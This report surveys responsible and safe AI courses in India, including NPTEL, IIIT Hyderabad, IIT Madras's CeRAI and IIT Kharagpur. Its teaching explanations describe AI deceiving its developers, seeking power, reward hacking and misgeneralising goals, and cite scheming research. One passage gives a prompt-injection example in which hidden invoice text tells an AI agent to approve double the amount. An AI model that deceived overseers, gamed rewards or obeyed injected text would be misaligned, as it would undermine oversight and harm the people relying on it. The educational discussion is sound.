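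A tutoring app, for example, might earn a reward equal to the share of questions that pupils answer correctly. Pupils learn from hard questions but get only half of them right, and learn nothing from easy ones but get 95 per cent right. Training therefore steers the app towards easy questions, which earn it 0.95 rather than 0.50. The training process has worked as intended, and the fault lies in the reward. Language models have a similar problem in practice. They often invent plausible facts, and people reward answers they believe, even when the answers are false. BlueDot Impact notes that fine-tuning the models on human feedback makes the inventions rarer but the remaining ones harder to recognise.

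Fixing the reward does not remove goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns a goal that fits its training but fails outside it. Suppose a program earns one point whenever it finds the exit of a maze, which is exactly what its designers want. In all 10,000 training mazes the exit happens to be a green door. The rules "go to the exit" and "go to the green door" both score 10,000, so the score does not favour the intended rule. In a new maze with a grey exit and a green cupboard, the program may still find its way efficiently but go to the cupboard, because it has learned the wrong goal.

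Google DeepMind's *A short course on AGI safety from the GDM Alignment team* treats this as a separate route to a misaligned goal from "specification gaming", its term for exploiting a flawed specification. The two need different remedies. If one training maze in a hundred had had a grey exit, the green-door rule would have scored only 9,900, and training would have favoured the intended rule. More varied training therefore helps, but developers can only include situations that they think of and can stage safely. For example, they cannot give a system real control of a power grid to test whether it would give up that control.

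Neither problem explains why a wrong goal should lead to catastrophe. Instrumental convergence is meant to explain this. For example, a program searching for a malaria drug and a program trading shares would both do better with more computing power, and both would fail if someone switched them off halfway. MIT's *Week 4*, from another AI safety course, covers it alongside the orthogonality thesis, the claim that high capability does not guarantee good values.

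Suppose an agent's situation can end in ten ways, and in one of them its operators switch it off at the start. If nothing is known about its goal, so that each ending is equally likely to be the one it ranks highest, it does best by staying on in nine cases out of ten. With a thousand possible endings, the figure is 999 in 1,000. This holds even if the agent has no fear of death, because staying on keeps more of the endings available.

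Kumaraguru lists power seeking and deception under the same heading. The argument that an agent would deceive its developers combines the earlier steps. If developers notice that an agent has learned a goal they did not intend, they will retrain it or shut it down, and it will not achieve that goal. An agent that can work this out would do better to act as they wish until they can no longer stop it. During training, it would look exactly like an agent with the right goal, as the green-door program did.

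The main objection is that the count assumes complete ignorance about the agent's goal, but developers choose the training and have some idea of what it produces. They train systems to carry out limited tasks and to stop when asked. An agent whose goal is to finish a report by five o'clock and then stop has no use for a power station. Even when a resource would help an agent, the agent may not go after it, because taking it may be difficult or risky, or may need planning far beyond the task. On this view, instrumental convergence is true of a tireless maximiser with an open-ended goal, but gives little reason to expect the same of the systems that companies sell.

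Defenders of the argument reply that the objection assumes training will instil the limits, when what a system learns may misgeneralise. A system that learned "stay within your permissions" and one that learned "stay within your permissions when someone is checking" could score the same. There is some evidence that this is more than a logical possibility. MIT's *Week 3* readings include Apollo Research's *Frontier Models are Capable of In-Context Scheming* (2024) and Anthropic's *From shortcuts to sabotage* (2025), which connects reward hacking with wider misalignment. Researchers designed the conditions for these studies, so the results are better evidence of what models can do than of how often they do it in ordinary use. The objection seems right about a chatbot that answers one question at a time, but it gets weaker as companies give agents longer tasks and broader permissions.

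The module's last topic is scalable oversight, or how people can supervise work they can't check unaided. BlueDot Impact's *AI Alignment (2023)* gives it two units. One covers task decomposition, where people split the work into pieces small enough to judge. A manager who cannot review a 50,000-line program might still check a 20-line function, although some faults exist only in how the pieces fit together. The other covers adversarial techniques, such as rewarding a second system for finding a mistake that a person can confirm. This technique helps less if both systems tend to miss the same mistakes.

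Nine of the ten units in BlueDot Impact's 2023 course have some counterpart in the Hyderabad course. The exception is agent foundations, the theoretical study of what it means to be an agent with goals. Kumaraguru compressed about five units into the AGI module and added a full module on robustness. AI Safety Fundamentals' *IIT Delhi AI Safety Careers Fellowship* describes weekly reading groups that follow a shortened version of the same curriculum without a professor. The Hyderabad course offers credit and adds coding assignments and a project.

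### Governance, careers and student projects

The fifth module covers misuse, technical tools for governance, job losses, and why AI regulation is hard to design and enforce. Its listed topics include no Indian law or policy. It ends with "visions for a post-AGI society" and advice on getting into safety research, which also comes up in the first module. Kumaraguru evidently hopes that some students will join the field, a goal that Open Philanthropy was also funding.

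The course prepares students mainly through the project. According to the syllabus, students are expected to design and run experiments on what current AI systems can do, and to develop and practise techniques for making them safer. They also write a blog post and make a video to explain the result to people outside the class. Precog's *RSAI Course Materials*, the course page for Spring 2026, links to the previous year's project reports, so new students can see what others managed in a term before choosing a topic.

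The same page sends students to two research programmes outside the university. SPAR pairs students and early-career researchers with mentors for part-time, remote projects. MATS is a full-time programme that places participants in "streams" under established safety researchers. Hubinger recalls in *The Hubinger lectures on AGI safety* that he lectured to MATS fellows in early 2023, when the programme was called SERI MATS. Precog links directly to SPAR's spring 2026 projects and the MATS streams for summer 2026. The links are useful in Hyderabad, where a student who enjoys the AGI module may know nobody else working on alignment. Both programmes choose among applicants, so the links are most helpful to students who already have a good project to show.

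### The edition in Brazil

Kumaraguru's material has also been used outside the campus, in the NPTEL course and in a summer school held in June 2024, according to the Centre for Responsible AI's *Summer School*. In May 2026 it was used at the Federal University of Minas Gerais (UFMG) in Belo Horizonte, Brazil. The UFMG version of Precog's *RSAI Course Materials* has four modules, on capabilities and risks, adversarial robustness, transparency and AGI, with the same titles as in Hyderabad.

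The module on governance and careers is missing, likely because a course taught in May has less time than one that lasts a semester. If something had to go, this was a sensible choice, since regulation differs between countries and a local lecturer could teach it better, whereas an attack on an image classifier works the same way in both places. However, the omitted module has the fullest treatment of misuse, which the first module only introduces. Brazilian students could still look at projects from the Spring 2026 class in Hyderabad, which have their own heading on the page. The page also kept the links to SPAR and MATS, though by May the spring round of SPAR projects was well under way or already over.

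## The national online course on NPTEL

*Responsible & Safe AI Systems*, the online version of Kumaraguru's course, covers most of what he leaves out on campus. It spends two weeks on privacy and fairness, then covers Indian law, hospitals and schools. It also includes a shorter version of the argument about AGI. Kumaraguru taught it with Balaraman Ravindran and Arun Rajkumar, two computer scientists from IIT Madras. Ravindran heads the institute's Centre for Responsible AI. Rajkumar wrote his doctorate on ranking things from pairwise comparisons, the kind of data developers now use to teach chatbots which answers people prefer.

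The course first ran from 22 July to 11 October 2024. It requires much less background than the campus version in Hyderabad. Learners need no earlier course in machine learning, though Kumaraguru and colleagues note that one "would help", and the first two weeks include a recap of deep learning. The online course also has no project, while the project in the campus version counts for half the marks.

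### The twelve weeks

The teachers published their plan in pairs of weeks.

| Weeks | Main topics |
|---|---|
| 1–2 | Growth of AI abilities; imminent risks, such as bias; long-term risks, including "Rogue AGI"; principles of responsible AI; adversarial attacks |
| 3–4 | Trojans; explainability; mechanistic interpretability; probing and model editing; critiques of transparency |
| 5–6 | Privacy and fairness |
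| 7–8 | Tools for measuring bias and auditing models; regulation in India, Europe and the United States; what AGI is and when it might arrive; power seeking and deception |
| 9–10 | Responsible AI in law, health care, education and a few other domains; policy |
| 11–12 | Panel discussions, a fireside chat and discussions of research papers |

Weeks 1 to 4 are close to the first three modules of the campus course. The two weeks on privacy and fairness are not broken down further, but the course description mentions "fairness in machine (un)learning" and consistency, both of which Precog researches.

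Weeks 7 and 8 are the most crowded. They begin with tools such as SHAP, which divides the credit for a model's decision among its inputs. Suppose the voice lender's model gives the average applicant a 50 per cent chance of repaying. For one woman, knowing only her income would raise the estimate to 70 per cent, knowing only her district would lower it to 40, and knowing both gives 45. SHAP adds the inputs in every possible order and averages the changes:

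- income: (20 + 5) / 2 = +12.5 points
- district: (−10 − 25) / 2 = −17.5 points

The two add up to −5, the difference between 50 and 45. An auditor can see that her district outweighed a good income, and might then ask whether the model is using district as a stand-in for language. SHAP can't show this, because it describes only how the model used its inputs, not why they are related to repayment. Grad-CAM, also on the list, does something similar for images, highlighting the regions that most affected a classifier's answer. It could show that a model for reading chest X-rays was relying on the hospital's label in the corner of the film.

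Over the next two weeks, the course covers law, including India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act (DPDP Act) and the European Union's AI Act, and then AGI, including power seeking and deception. The two weeks after that cover courts, clinics and classrooms.

This order makes the AGI argument harder to follow. On campus, goal misspecification and misgeneralisation lead into power seeking by explaining how a system could end up with a goal that nobody intended. Online, those two topics come in weeks 1 and 2, in separate lists of imminent and long-term risks, and power seeking follows about six weeks later. Learners who have forgotten the early lectures may wonder why an AI would seek power. The online plan also doesn't mention scalable oversight, so learners hear about the danger of deception but less about how researchers are trying to address it. The interpretability lectures in weeks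 3 and 4 partly fill this gap.

Combining the subjects still has an advantage over teaching two separate courses, because few students would seek out both. A student who enrols out of interest in biased hiring software will also hear the case for worrying about losing control of AI, and one who enrols because of AGI will also have to think about Indian courts.

### What the enrolment figures measure

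The 2024 run had 11,880 enrolments and 5,114 exam registrations, about 43 per cent of enrolments. Across all NPTEL courses, the share has been about a fifth since NPTEL began, and was about a third in early 2026.

Registrations are a better measure of intent than enrolments, which mostly measure curiosity, because registering costs money. But registrations don't show much about what learners thought of the whole course, because registration closed on 16 August 2024, the Friday of the fourth week. By then learners had reached Trojans and interpretability but not fairness, Indian law or AGI.

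Neither number shows how many people earned a certificate. One college's records give an idea of how the stages relate. In K.S.R. College of Engineering's *NPTEL Certification Details*, the computer science department of this college in Tiruchengode, Tamil Nadu, counted its students' results in all NPTEL courses from January to April 2024:

| Stage | Students | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
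| Enrolled | 367 | – |
| Registered for the exam | 331 | 90% |
| Sat the exam | 329 | 99% |
| Passed | 297 | 90% |

Almost everyone at the college who paid for the exam took it, and nine in ten of them passed. If the 5,114 people who registered for *Responsible & Safe AI Systems* had done as well, about 4,600 would have certificates. NPTEL's overall rate of about 65 certificates per 100 registrations would give about 3,300. The estimate based on the college is probably too high, since a department that keeps such records is likely to follow up with its students.

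The department also lost only a tenth of its students between enrolment and registration, whereas the national course lost more than half. Students have a reason to pay if their college counts the credits, but an engineer who enrols out of interest can watch every lecture for free.

Colleges were giving students that reason before the course began. CBIT's *Additional Minor Engineering Courses 2024 25 July December* (2024), a tentative list that an engineering college in Hyderabad drew up two months before the first lecture, counts the course towards a minor in information security, alongside courses on secure computation and practical cyber security. That classification suits the lectures on attacks and poisoned data better than those on fairness. SIT's *Scheme and Syllabus VII to VIII Sem AIML* (2026), from another engineering college, lists the course among ten online professional electives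 suggested for final-year students of AI and machine learning, including Ethical Hacking and Large Language Models. College teachers also have an incentive to take the course, because NPTEL treats a twelve-week course as equal to one and a half of the week-long training programmes that lecturers take.

The size of the class limits how much attention each learner can get. Precog's page for the 2024 course names two teaching assistants, or nearly 6,000 enrolments for each. Two assistants would be enough to run a forum and write quizzes, but far too few to read essays from the whole class on questions such as whether AGI is dangerous.

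### How a learner earns, or loses, the certificate

A learner's final score combines the assignments and the exam, each marked out of 100:

final score = 0.25 × (average of the best 8 assignments out of 12) + 0.75 × (exam mark)

The 40 per cent minimum on each part is 10 of the 25 marks for assignments and 30 of the 75 for the exam.

Suppose a learner averages 36 on her best eight assignments and gets 88 in the exam. She earns 9 marks for the assignments and 66 for the exam, a total of 75, but gets no certificate because her assignment average is below 40. A classmate who averages 40 on the assignments and gets 40 in the exam earns 10 and 30 marks, and passes with a total of 40. With an assignment average of 40, she would have had a total of 76, which is "Elite + Silver", the second-highest band in the grades that K.S.R. College of Engineering recorded.

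Only the best eight assignments count, so a learner can skip four without losing a mark. This is a sensible allowance for illness, college exams and late starters, as enrolment stayed open until the first day of the third week. Each missed assignment after the fourth lowers the final score by up to 3.125 marks, about as much as losing four marks in the exam.

A learner can reach the minimum assignment score by the end of week four, before the course covers fairness or power seeking. If she gets full marks on the first four assignments and then submits nothing, her average is 400 / 8 = 50, assuming that missing work counts as zero. That is worth 12.5 marks, which is enough to meet the requirement.

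She would still have to pass the exam, which carries three-quarters of the marks. But if the exam drew equally on all six pairs of weeks, each pair would be worth 12.5 of the 75 marks, and someone who knew nothing about weeks 5 to 8 could still earn up to 50, well above the 30 required. A certificate holder may have learned almost nothing about fairness, or almost nothing about AGI. Most courses with a single pass mark have this weakness, but it matters more here because the course joins two subjects that many students regard as separate. An employer who wants someone to audit a model for bias can't tell from the certificate which half the applicant studied.

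### Running 2024 lectures in 2026

NPTEL's July 2026 course list marks *Responsible & Safe AI Systems* as a rerun. This is normal on the platform, where Careers360 counts about seven in eight of that term's courses as reruns or upgraded reruns. Recording lectures is expensive, and the material in most subjects changes so little that learners lose nothing by watching older ones.

NPTEL also gives people another chance at the exam. In *Exam Registration is open now for Jan 2026 courses!*, a reminder to former learners on a different course, it invited anyone who had enrolled in either of the previous two terms and had missed or failed the exam to take it. They did not need to enrol again, and NPTEL kept their best assignment average. This helps learners who did the weekly work but missed or failed the exam. It doesn't help the woman with 9 marks for assignments and 66 for the exam, who would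 have to do more assignments. If the same two-term limit applied in July 2026, people who failed in November 2024 would have to start again.

The age of the lectures is a bigger problem for a course on AI risk. In a plain rerun, learners normally watch the original recordings, and parts of these have dated much faster than others. The mathematical definitions of fairness, the way an attacker alters a photograph and the reasoning behind instrumental convergence haven't aged.

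The lectures on regulation are out of date. The 2024 plan includes a "US presidential declaration", presumably President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The EU's AI Act came into force on 1 August 2024, during the second week of the course, but its main duties had not yet taken effect. India had passed the DPDP Act, but the government did not publish the rules for implementing it until November 2025. The plan also lists "Indian context", but the national AI governance guidelines, drafted by Ravindran's committee, did not come out until 2025.

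The teachers then have to decide how to mark a question about American policy, since a learner who follows the news would answer differently from one who follows the lecture. The simplest solution is to leave such questions out, but the regulation lectures would then count for less towards the certificate.

Weeks 7 and 8 also cover when AGI could be achieved. Any forecast recorded in 2024 is now out of date, because AI agents have since moved from short tasks to long ones with little supervision. The lectures, which ended on 11 October 2024, predate Apollo Research's experiments on scheming by frontier models and Anthropic's work connecting reward hacking with wider misalignment. Learners who rely on the recordings will hear the argument that a capable agent might deceive its overseers without some of the best experiments on the question, and may think the worry is more speculative than it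 is.

Old recordings weaken the alignment part of the course more than the fairness part. Fairness has a stable core, with many well-documented examples from before 2024. The argument that AI poses catastrophic risks depends more on what the newest systems can do, so two years make a larger difference to it.

There is a good argument for running the course anyway, because without a rerun there is no exam that term and no credit, and many colleges have no one else to teach the subject. The teachers can also update the course without a studio by writing new assignments and adding a reading list on recent experiments to the slides and online material they share with learners. Re-recording the first fortnight and weeks 7 and 8, about twelve of the thirty-six hours of video, would cover most of what has dated. Kumaraguru also has newer material from the campus course, and online learners could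 start with the student projects that Precog links to.

### Language

Kumaraguru and colleagues teach the course in English, and NPTEL's July 2026 list shows no translation into an Indian language. The same list shows three for Ravindran's machine learning course. The difference makes sense because machine learning has a much larger audience and its basic lectures stay useful for years, while the responsible AI course's 2024 lectures on regulation now contain mistakes.

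Most of the engineering students who take the course for credit already study in English. The language is a greater obstacle for others who might want the course, such as a teacher whose school has bought marking software or a district official who has to decide whether to trust a scoring system. The course's teachers describe their audience as "Anybody interested", and their own principles of responsible AI include inclusive development.

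These platforms already host some teaching in Indian languages. The Hyderabad law university NALSAR offers a basic course on the Constitution in Telugu through NPTEL. DT Next, a Chennai newspaper, reported on six introductory AI courses in Hindi on SWAYAM Plus, a job-skills platform that IIT Madras runs under the education ministry. Each takes 25 to 45 hours, and learners can pay for a certificate after an online exam. Someone who reads Hindi more easily than English can therefore learn to use AI on a government platform, but may have to switch languages to take a full course on its risks. If NPTEL translated only part of *Responsible & Safe AI Systems*, the two weeks on privacy and fairness would be the best choice, because they should stay accurate longest and cover harms that those learners are likely to meet first.

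### Other NPTEL courses on AI ethics and law

Two shorter NPTEL courses cover the ethical and legal side of AI but not the technical side. Prakash, at IIIT Bangalore, taught one of them, *Towards an Ethical Digital Society*, in February and March 2026. The four-week, one-credit course was for anyone with a bachelor's degree in any subject. It covered AI together with digital data and infrastructure, and its topics included digital identity and inclusion, smart cities and equity, data justice and algorithmic fairness. Prakash calls these technologies "complex sociotechnical assemblages", meaning that the people and institutions around a system matter as much as its code. In the case of the voice lender, he would presumably ask why the bank is the only source of credit in the district before asking about the model's error rates.

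Srinivas of NALSAR taught the law course, *Artificial Intelligence, Law and Justice*, for two credits over eight weeks from August to October 2025. He begins with the rule of law and the use of AI in Indian courts, including SUPACE, a research tool for Supreme Court judges, and goes on to copyright, employment, health and competition law, human rights and the Constitution. Weeks 5 and 6 cover responsible AI and explainable AI. Explanation has a particular meaning in law, because a person who loses a case is entitled to reasons that a higher court can review. A SHAP chart shows which inputs mattered to a model's output, but that is not a legal reason. His reading list includes NITI Aayog's reports on AI, so law students may read the national strategy more closely than engineers do.

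Neither plan mentions alignment or loss of control. This omission matters less than it would in a computer science course, because both teachers set out to cover institutions that already use AI. But lawyers could contribute to the study of loss of control, for example on who is liable when an AI agent acts against its owner's instructions.

The assessment is similar. Prakash counts the best three of four assignments and Srinivas the best six of eight, so learners can skip a quarter of them, compared with a third in *Responsible & Safe AI Systems*.

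Prakash's course had 1,103 enrolments and 264 exam registrations, about 24 per cent, but NPTEL still marked it as "Ongoing" at that point, and registrations may have risen before the 27 February deadline. Srinivas's course had 2,212 enrolments before his first lecture and no exam registrations yet. These figures are fair evidence that thousands of people want such courses, but they don't reliably show that the Hyderabad and Madras course is several times more popular, because its figures are final and it is worth more credits.

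NALSAR's *NPTEL Online Certification Courses* lists a rerun of the law course for July 2026 and a new eight-week course by Srinivas, *Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. He is now an associate faculty fellow at IIT Madras's Centre for Responsible AI, as is Kumaraguru. The list also includes a new four-week course by Amita Dhanda and Nilesh Singit on technology and disability, a subject the 2018 national strategy omitted.

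## Training by the Centre for Responsible AI at IIT Madras

Most of the teachers of these online courses are affiliated with the Centre for Responsible AI (CeRAI) at IIT Madras. Ravindran heads it, and Kumaraguru and Srinivas are fellows. CeRAI and the school it belongs to also train people outside degree courses, including managers and government officials. Together, the published outlines of this training cover fairness, law and how to buy AI systems, but none mentions alignment or catastrophic risk.

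### Funding, staff and research

The Robert Bosch Centre for Data Science and Artificial Intelligence, an older research centre at IIT Madras, launched the Centre for Responsible AI (CeRAI) in April 2023, according to IndiaAI. CeRAI calls itself a "virtual" centre, which probably means its professors keep their posts in other departments. Companies can join as members. According to The Times of India's *IIT Madras opens 'Centre for Responsible AI', Google joins onboard as member* (2023), Google was the first "platinum" member and gave $1 million, and CeRAI already planned to offer training to "all stakeholders". Ericsson joined at the same level for five years (Ericsson, 2023).

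CeRAI is now part of the Wadhwani School of Data Science and Artificial Intelligence, which IIT Madras founded in 2024 with money from its former student Sunil Wadhwani. Ravindran's NPTEL biography lists him as head of the school, its department, the Bosch centre and CeRAI. CeRAI's staff include Sudarsun Santhiappan, who leads research, senior research scientist Gokul Krishnan and policy analyst Omir Kumar, according to CeRAI's *Launches at the Conclave on AI Governance*.

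CeRAI has three research themes, called "Making AI understandable", "Safe AI" and "AI and Society". CeRAI's *Projects* lists 25 projects and tags five as safe AI, but two of those five are about fairness. One tests whether language models are ready for Indian legal work, and the other edits a model to make it fairer. The project closest to alignment, on deception by autonomous agents, is tagged as ethics and explainability instead. Ravindran co-wrote the resulting paper, which looks at deception in law-making. CeRAI's researchers therefore study behaviour that concerns people who work on loss of control, but a student who looked only at the projects tagged as safe AI would miss this work.

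Some students learn by working on the centre's research. A postgraduate fellow and an undergraduate are the first two authors of IndiCASA, a set of about 2,500 sentences that pairs stereotypes about caste, gender, religion, disability and economic status with their opposites. Experts in linguistics and social science reviewed the sentences, and researchers can use the pairs to check whether a language model favours the stereotypes. American test sets rarely cover caste, which makes IndiCASA useful for courses on fairness in India.

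### The summer school for research students

IIT Madras hosted a summer school on responsible and safe AI from 2 to 15 June 2024. It was one of the annual schools of ACM India, the Indian arm of the Association for Computing Machinery, an international society for computer scientists. Students applied by 10 April, and only those selected paid a fee. ACM India charged Rs 2,500 for its schools in 2023 and Rs 3,000 plus tax in 2025 (ACM India, 2023, 2025), so the 2024 fee was probably similar. ACM India describes one of these schools as equivalent to a semester course.

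Precog (2024) aimed the school at students who wanted to do advanced research. Its topics included fairness, interpretability, unlearning and consistency, which is whether a model gives the same answer when a question is reworded. One topic was fairness in unlearning. Removing people's data from a model protects their privacy but can make the model less fair. Suppose 300 of a lender's 400 Santali-speaking customers ask it to delete their data, while few of its 10,000 Hindi-speaking customers do. The lender should remove all the deleted records from its model, but the model would then have examples from only 100 Santali speakers and might make worse decisions about them than before.

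Precog's outline for the school doesn't list law, procurement or alignment. Students may still have come across alignment in class, because the teachers drew on Kumaraguru's course material, which includes the argument about AGI.

### The two-week course for managers

*Responsible AI – Tour* is a course for people in senior policy and decision-making roles in the AI industry. The Wadhwani School and IIT Madras's outreach centre offered it, and Ravindran and Srinivas taught it. It ran in May and October 2024 and cost Rs 23,600 including 18 per cent tax, with an early-registration discount for the first run. Participants watched videos released on Fridays and joined a live session on Saturdays.

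IIT Madras' *Responsible AI* sets out the two weeks. The first week begins with real cases of AI systems going wrong, then covers principles including fairness, accountability, safety and privacy. It also covers bias and other problems common to machine learning, followed by problems particular to generative AI, such as invented facts, deepfakes and copyright infringement. The second week covers ways to measure bias, audits, tools such as SHAP, and the law in India, Europe and the United States. It also includes informed consent and participatory design, in which the people a system will affect help shape it.

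Most of this also appears in the NPTEL course, which started two months after the first run of the Tour. Some of the wording is the same, including the unusual entry "US presidential declaration". The Tour leaves out the lectures on AGI, power seeking and deception, so it covers less about loss of control than the NPTEL course, although managers paid Rs 23,600 for the Tour and the NPTEL lectures are free to watch.

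The course lasts only two weeks, and executives whose companies handle customer data have good reason to put data protection law first. But a short discussion of alignment would fit naturally into the first week, which covers prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text an AI system will read. For example, a supplier might put a line in white type on an invoice telling the customer's AI agent to approve double the amount. Managers who have seen an agent follow an attacker's instruction are well placed to ask what else, such as a badly chosen performance target, might make it depart from their own instructions.

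The certificate is easier to earn than NPTEL's. IIT Madras combines marks for assignments, quizzes and attendance at the live sessions into one score. It gives a certificate marked "Participated" for at least 25 per cent, "Completed" for at least 50 and "Successfully completed" for at least 75.

### The programme for government officials

On 19 December 2025 CeRAI announced a programme to train government officials, with Google and Digital Futures Lab as partners. Digital Futures Lab is an independent research studio founded by CeRAI fellow Urvashi Aneja. Officials will learn the basics of AI, how to judge a product before buying it, and how to use AI responsibly within India's policies, according to IIT Madras (2025). They will also assess how ready their departments are to use AI. The announcement doesn't include the programme's length, fee or target number of officials, and the notices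 for the summer school and the Tour don't include attendance figures.

The organisers were still developing the curriculum on the day of the launch. CeRAI scheduled an invitation-only discussion of officials' skills for that evening, after the public sessions of its *Conclave on Strengthening Human Capital for the AI Era*, and promised a revised curriculum framework based on the discussion.

Procurement is probably the most useful subject on the list, because a department's best chance to demand evidence is before it signs the contract. Suppose a vendor offers software that screens pension applications and is right 95 per cent of the time. In a test on 10,000 applications, it might be right for 97 per cent of the 9,000 Hindi speakers and only 77 per cent of the 1,000 Santali speakers. The vendor's figure is accurate:

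0.9 × 97 + 0.1 × 77 = 95

Yet the software gets nearly a quarter of Santali speakers' applications wrong. An official who knows to ask for results by language would find this out with one email. CeRAI has also built a tool that could help. It simulates conversations with a chatbot and scores the answers, using more than 400 test cases in several Indian languages.

The curriculum includes "risks, limitations and governance requirements", which could cover loss of control but doesn't mention it. There is a practical case for including it that doesn't depend on when AGI will arrive. The 2025 guidelines recommend human oversight in sensitive sectors, and the officials who buy the systems will have to make that oversight work. For an agent that can change pension records, they would need to specify what it may change, who reads its logs, and how the department can stop it and undo what it did.

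### What CeRAI added in 2026

CeRAI's *Events* lists four events for 2026: a seminar on energy-saving hardware, a discussion of safe AI in education at the New Delhi summit, a symposium on the planet's future, and an industry conclave on measuring and governing AI. None of them is a new course. At the conclave, the institute's director released a CeRAI paper, *A Frugal AI Framework for India*, according to Deccan Chronicle's *IIT-M Researchers Moot 'Frugal AI' Model For India* (2026).

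The teaching seems to have peaked in 2024. All eight entries on the Wadhwani School's *Education* page, which lists its training, date from April to July of that year, though the school may have stopped updating the page. Since then CeRAI has put on more events where officials, companies and researchers discuss policy. Only one of the 31 entries on its events page since 2023 has "alignment" in the title, a June 2024 talk on crises and language models by Ashique KhudaBukhsh of the Rochester Institute of Technology.

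### What Ravindran thinks students should learn

Ravindran discussed teaching at a conference of Mozilla's Responsible Computing Challenge, which supports the teaching of ethics in computer science. According to Kumar in *Responsible Computing*, he talked more about what graduates will need to know than about particular university courses. He suggested that children may no longer need to learn the exact syntax of a programming language, but will need its core concepts to think through a problem and direct the AI tools that write the code. He took a similar view of art, where someone still has to recognise which AI-generated images are good.

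Ravindran argued that no single definition of fairness will suit every sector, so experts from several disciplines have to work out standards for each one. He also wanted people in India to think about caste, religion and language where Americans might concentrate on race. A university that followed this advice would probably teach fairness through examples from hospitals, banks and courts, with doctors and lawyers taking part, instead of through one general lecture.

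His example shows how hard this is. Gender matters in designing a health system, he said, but may not matter in a system that grants loans on the basis of credit scores. A lender can reasonably keep gender out of its model, but the credit scores may still reflect the fact that many women have never had a loan in their own name, and an auditor can't check for that without knowing which applicants are women. Students need to learn when a model should ignore a characteristic and why the people who test it usually still need data on that characteristic.

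Ravindran also compared an AI model to a car's engine. Just as a safe car needs brakes and airbags, a safe AI system needs filters, monitoring, good data and checks after release. This is sound advice for nearly every AI product that companies now sell. The comparison fails for the alignment argument, because an agent that had learned to deceive its overseers might work against these safeguards, whereas an engine never works against the brakes.

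He doesn't dismiss that worry, and part of his NPTEL course with Kumaraguru and Rajkumar covers it. CeRAI's *Resources* includes a 2024 newspaper article he wrote with Krishnan Narayanan, *AI safety isn't just about preventing a 'rogue AI'*. He seems to object that the worry draws attention away from other risks. In India, the other risks are more likely to draw attention away from it, because most courses and nearly all the public money go to them.

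### Advising the government

CeRAI says it wants to become "the standard body in the country" for recommending AI guidelines and policies. Ravindran chaired the committee that drafted the 2025 governance guidelines. CeRAI also lists him as an author of the Reserve Bank of India's 2025 framework for the responsible use of AI in finance (FREE-AI) and the health ministry's 2026 strategy for AI in healthcare (SAHI).

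CeRAI's research and government policy sometimes overlap. In October 2025, Ravindran and his colleague Geetha Raju published a paper proposing a national system for reporting AI incidents, with linked databases and one central portal. The government's guidelines, released a month later, also recommended a national incident database. Ravindran worked on both, so the dates don't show which influenced the other.

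CeRAI's researchers also meet often with government officials. Abhishek Singh, a senior official at the electronics and IT ministry, spoke at CeRAI's first workshop in 2023 and later wrote a report with Ravindran on responsible AI in public services. In October 2025, as head of the IndiaAI Mission, he told a CeRAI conclave that India had chosen to regulate only the harm AI causes (The Week, *To encourage innovation we chose to regulate only harm caused by AI*, 2025). He argued that heavier rules at this stage might help big foreign technology companies at the expense of Indian ones.

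The largest of these meetings was a conclave on "Safe and Trusted AI" on 10 and 11 December 2025, ahead of the New Delhi summit. CeRAI hosted it with the IndiaAI Mission, according to the Press Information Bureau's *IIT Madras and IndiaAI Mission to Host Global Conclave* (2025). Ravindran chaired the summit's working group on the same subject, and an official from the Mission said the talks would contribute to the leaders' declaration, according to an announcement by IIT Madras (2025). Much of the discussion was about an "AI Safety Commons", a shared collection of datasets, tests and tools that countries without large AI laboratories could use.

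The provisional speaker list in CeRAI's *Conclave on Safe and Trusted AI* includes people from Anthropic, Britain's AI Security Institute and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for companies that build the most capable models. Much of these organisations' work concerns catastrophic risk. CeRAI had therefore invited people who could teach the subject, but it put them on panels about the commons and about applying governance guidelines. Two sessions were closed discussions of about 20 people each, so most students would not have heard them.

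### One group in policy and teaching

CeRAI came to shape both policy and teaching partly because India had few people who could do either. Ministries that need a committee on responsible AI and universities that need a course on it both turn to the few professors who have published on the subject, and each appointment makes the next more likely. Because Ravindran heads four units at IIT Madras, he can also move an idea from a research project into a course without asking many others.

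Officials who take the new programme can ask the guidelines' main drafter to explain vague sentences. Students learn about policy from someone who has argued for it in a ministry. Teachers can cover research such as IndiCASA in the year it appears, and officials can ask questions that lead researchers back to problems Indian departments have.

The main drawback is that the same blind spots can appear in all of the group's work. If the group gives little attention to catastrophic risk, the guidelines, the managers' course and the officials' programme will all cover it too little, and their agreement will look like independent confirmation. Teachers may also find it harder to invite criticism of rules they helped to write. A good class would spend an hour arguing about whether the guidelines are wise to put innovation ahead of restraint.

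Google's role creates a separate difficulty. The company has funded CeRAI since 2023 and now supports a programme that teaches officials how to choose AI products, while selling such products itself. This doesn't show that Google has influenced the teaching, and the programme might not exist without its money. But lessons on procurement should prepare officials to turn suppliers down, and Google is a likely supplier.

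CeRAI could address these problems at little expense. It could publish its full curriculum for officials, say who wrote each part, and keep companies that sell AI out of the procurement module. It could also assign critiques of the national policy alongside the policy, and ask one of the safety researchers it already invites to conclaves to teach a session on loss of control.

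## Two separate courses at IIT Kharagpur, one on ethics and one on safety

Animesh Mukherjee, a professor of computer science at IIT Kharagpur in West Bengal, teaches fairness and alignment as separate subjects. In spring 2026 he taught "AI and Ethics" (CS60016) alone and a course on the safety of generative AI with a colleague, Pawan Goyal. IIT Kharagpur (2026) scheduled the safety course for three hours a week in Room 107, the same room as the ethics course. Students could attend both because the hours didn't clash.

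| | AI and Ethics | Safety of generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Main topics | Definitions of discrimination, bias and fairness; fair classification, regression, clustering and ranking; fairness in online shopping and food delivery; explainability | Preference training; attacks and robustness; model editing and merging; unlearning; mechanistic interpretability; scalable oversight; watermarking; "superalignment" |
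| Exams | 60% | 60% |
| Assignments | 25% | 25% |
| Attendance | 15% | 15% |

IIT Kharagpur's *AI and Ethics* (2026) begins with two famous cases: the news site ProPublica's investigation of software that American courts used to predict reoffending, and *Gender Shades*, an audit which found that commercial face-analysis systems made most of their mistakes on darker-skinned women. Later topics concern markets. If a shopping site with 100 sellers shows its ten most popular products to each of 1,000 customers, 90 sellers get none of the 10,000 places. FairRec, a method on the syllabus, guarantees sellers a minimum share. The site might reserve 50 places for each seller, half the total, and fill the rest according to customers' tastes.

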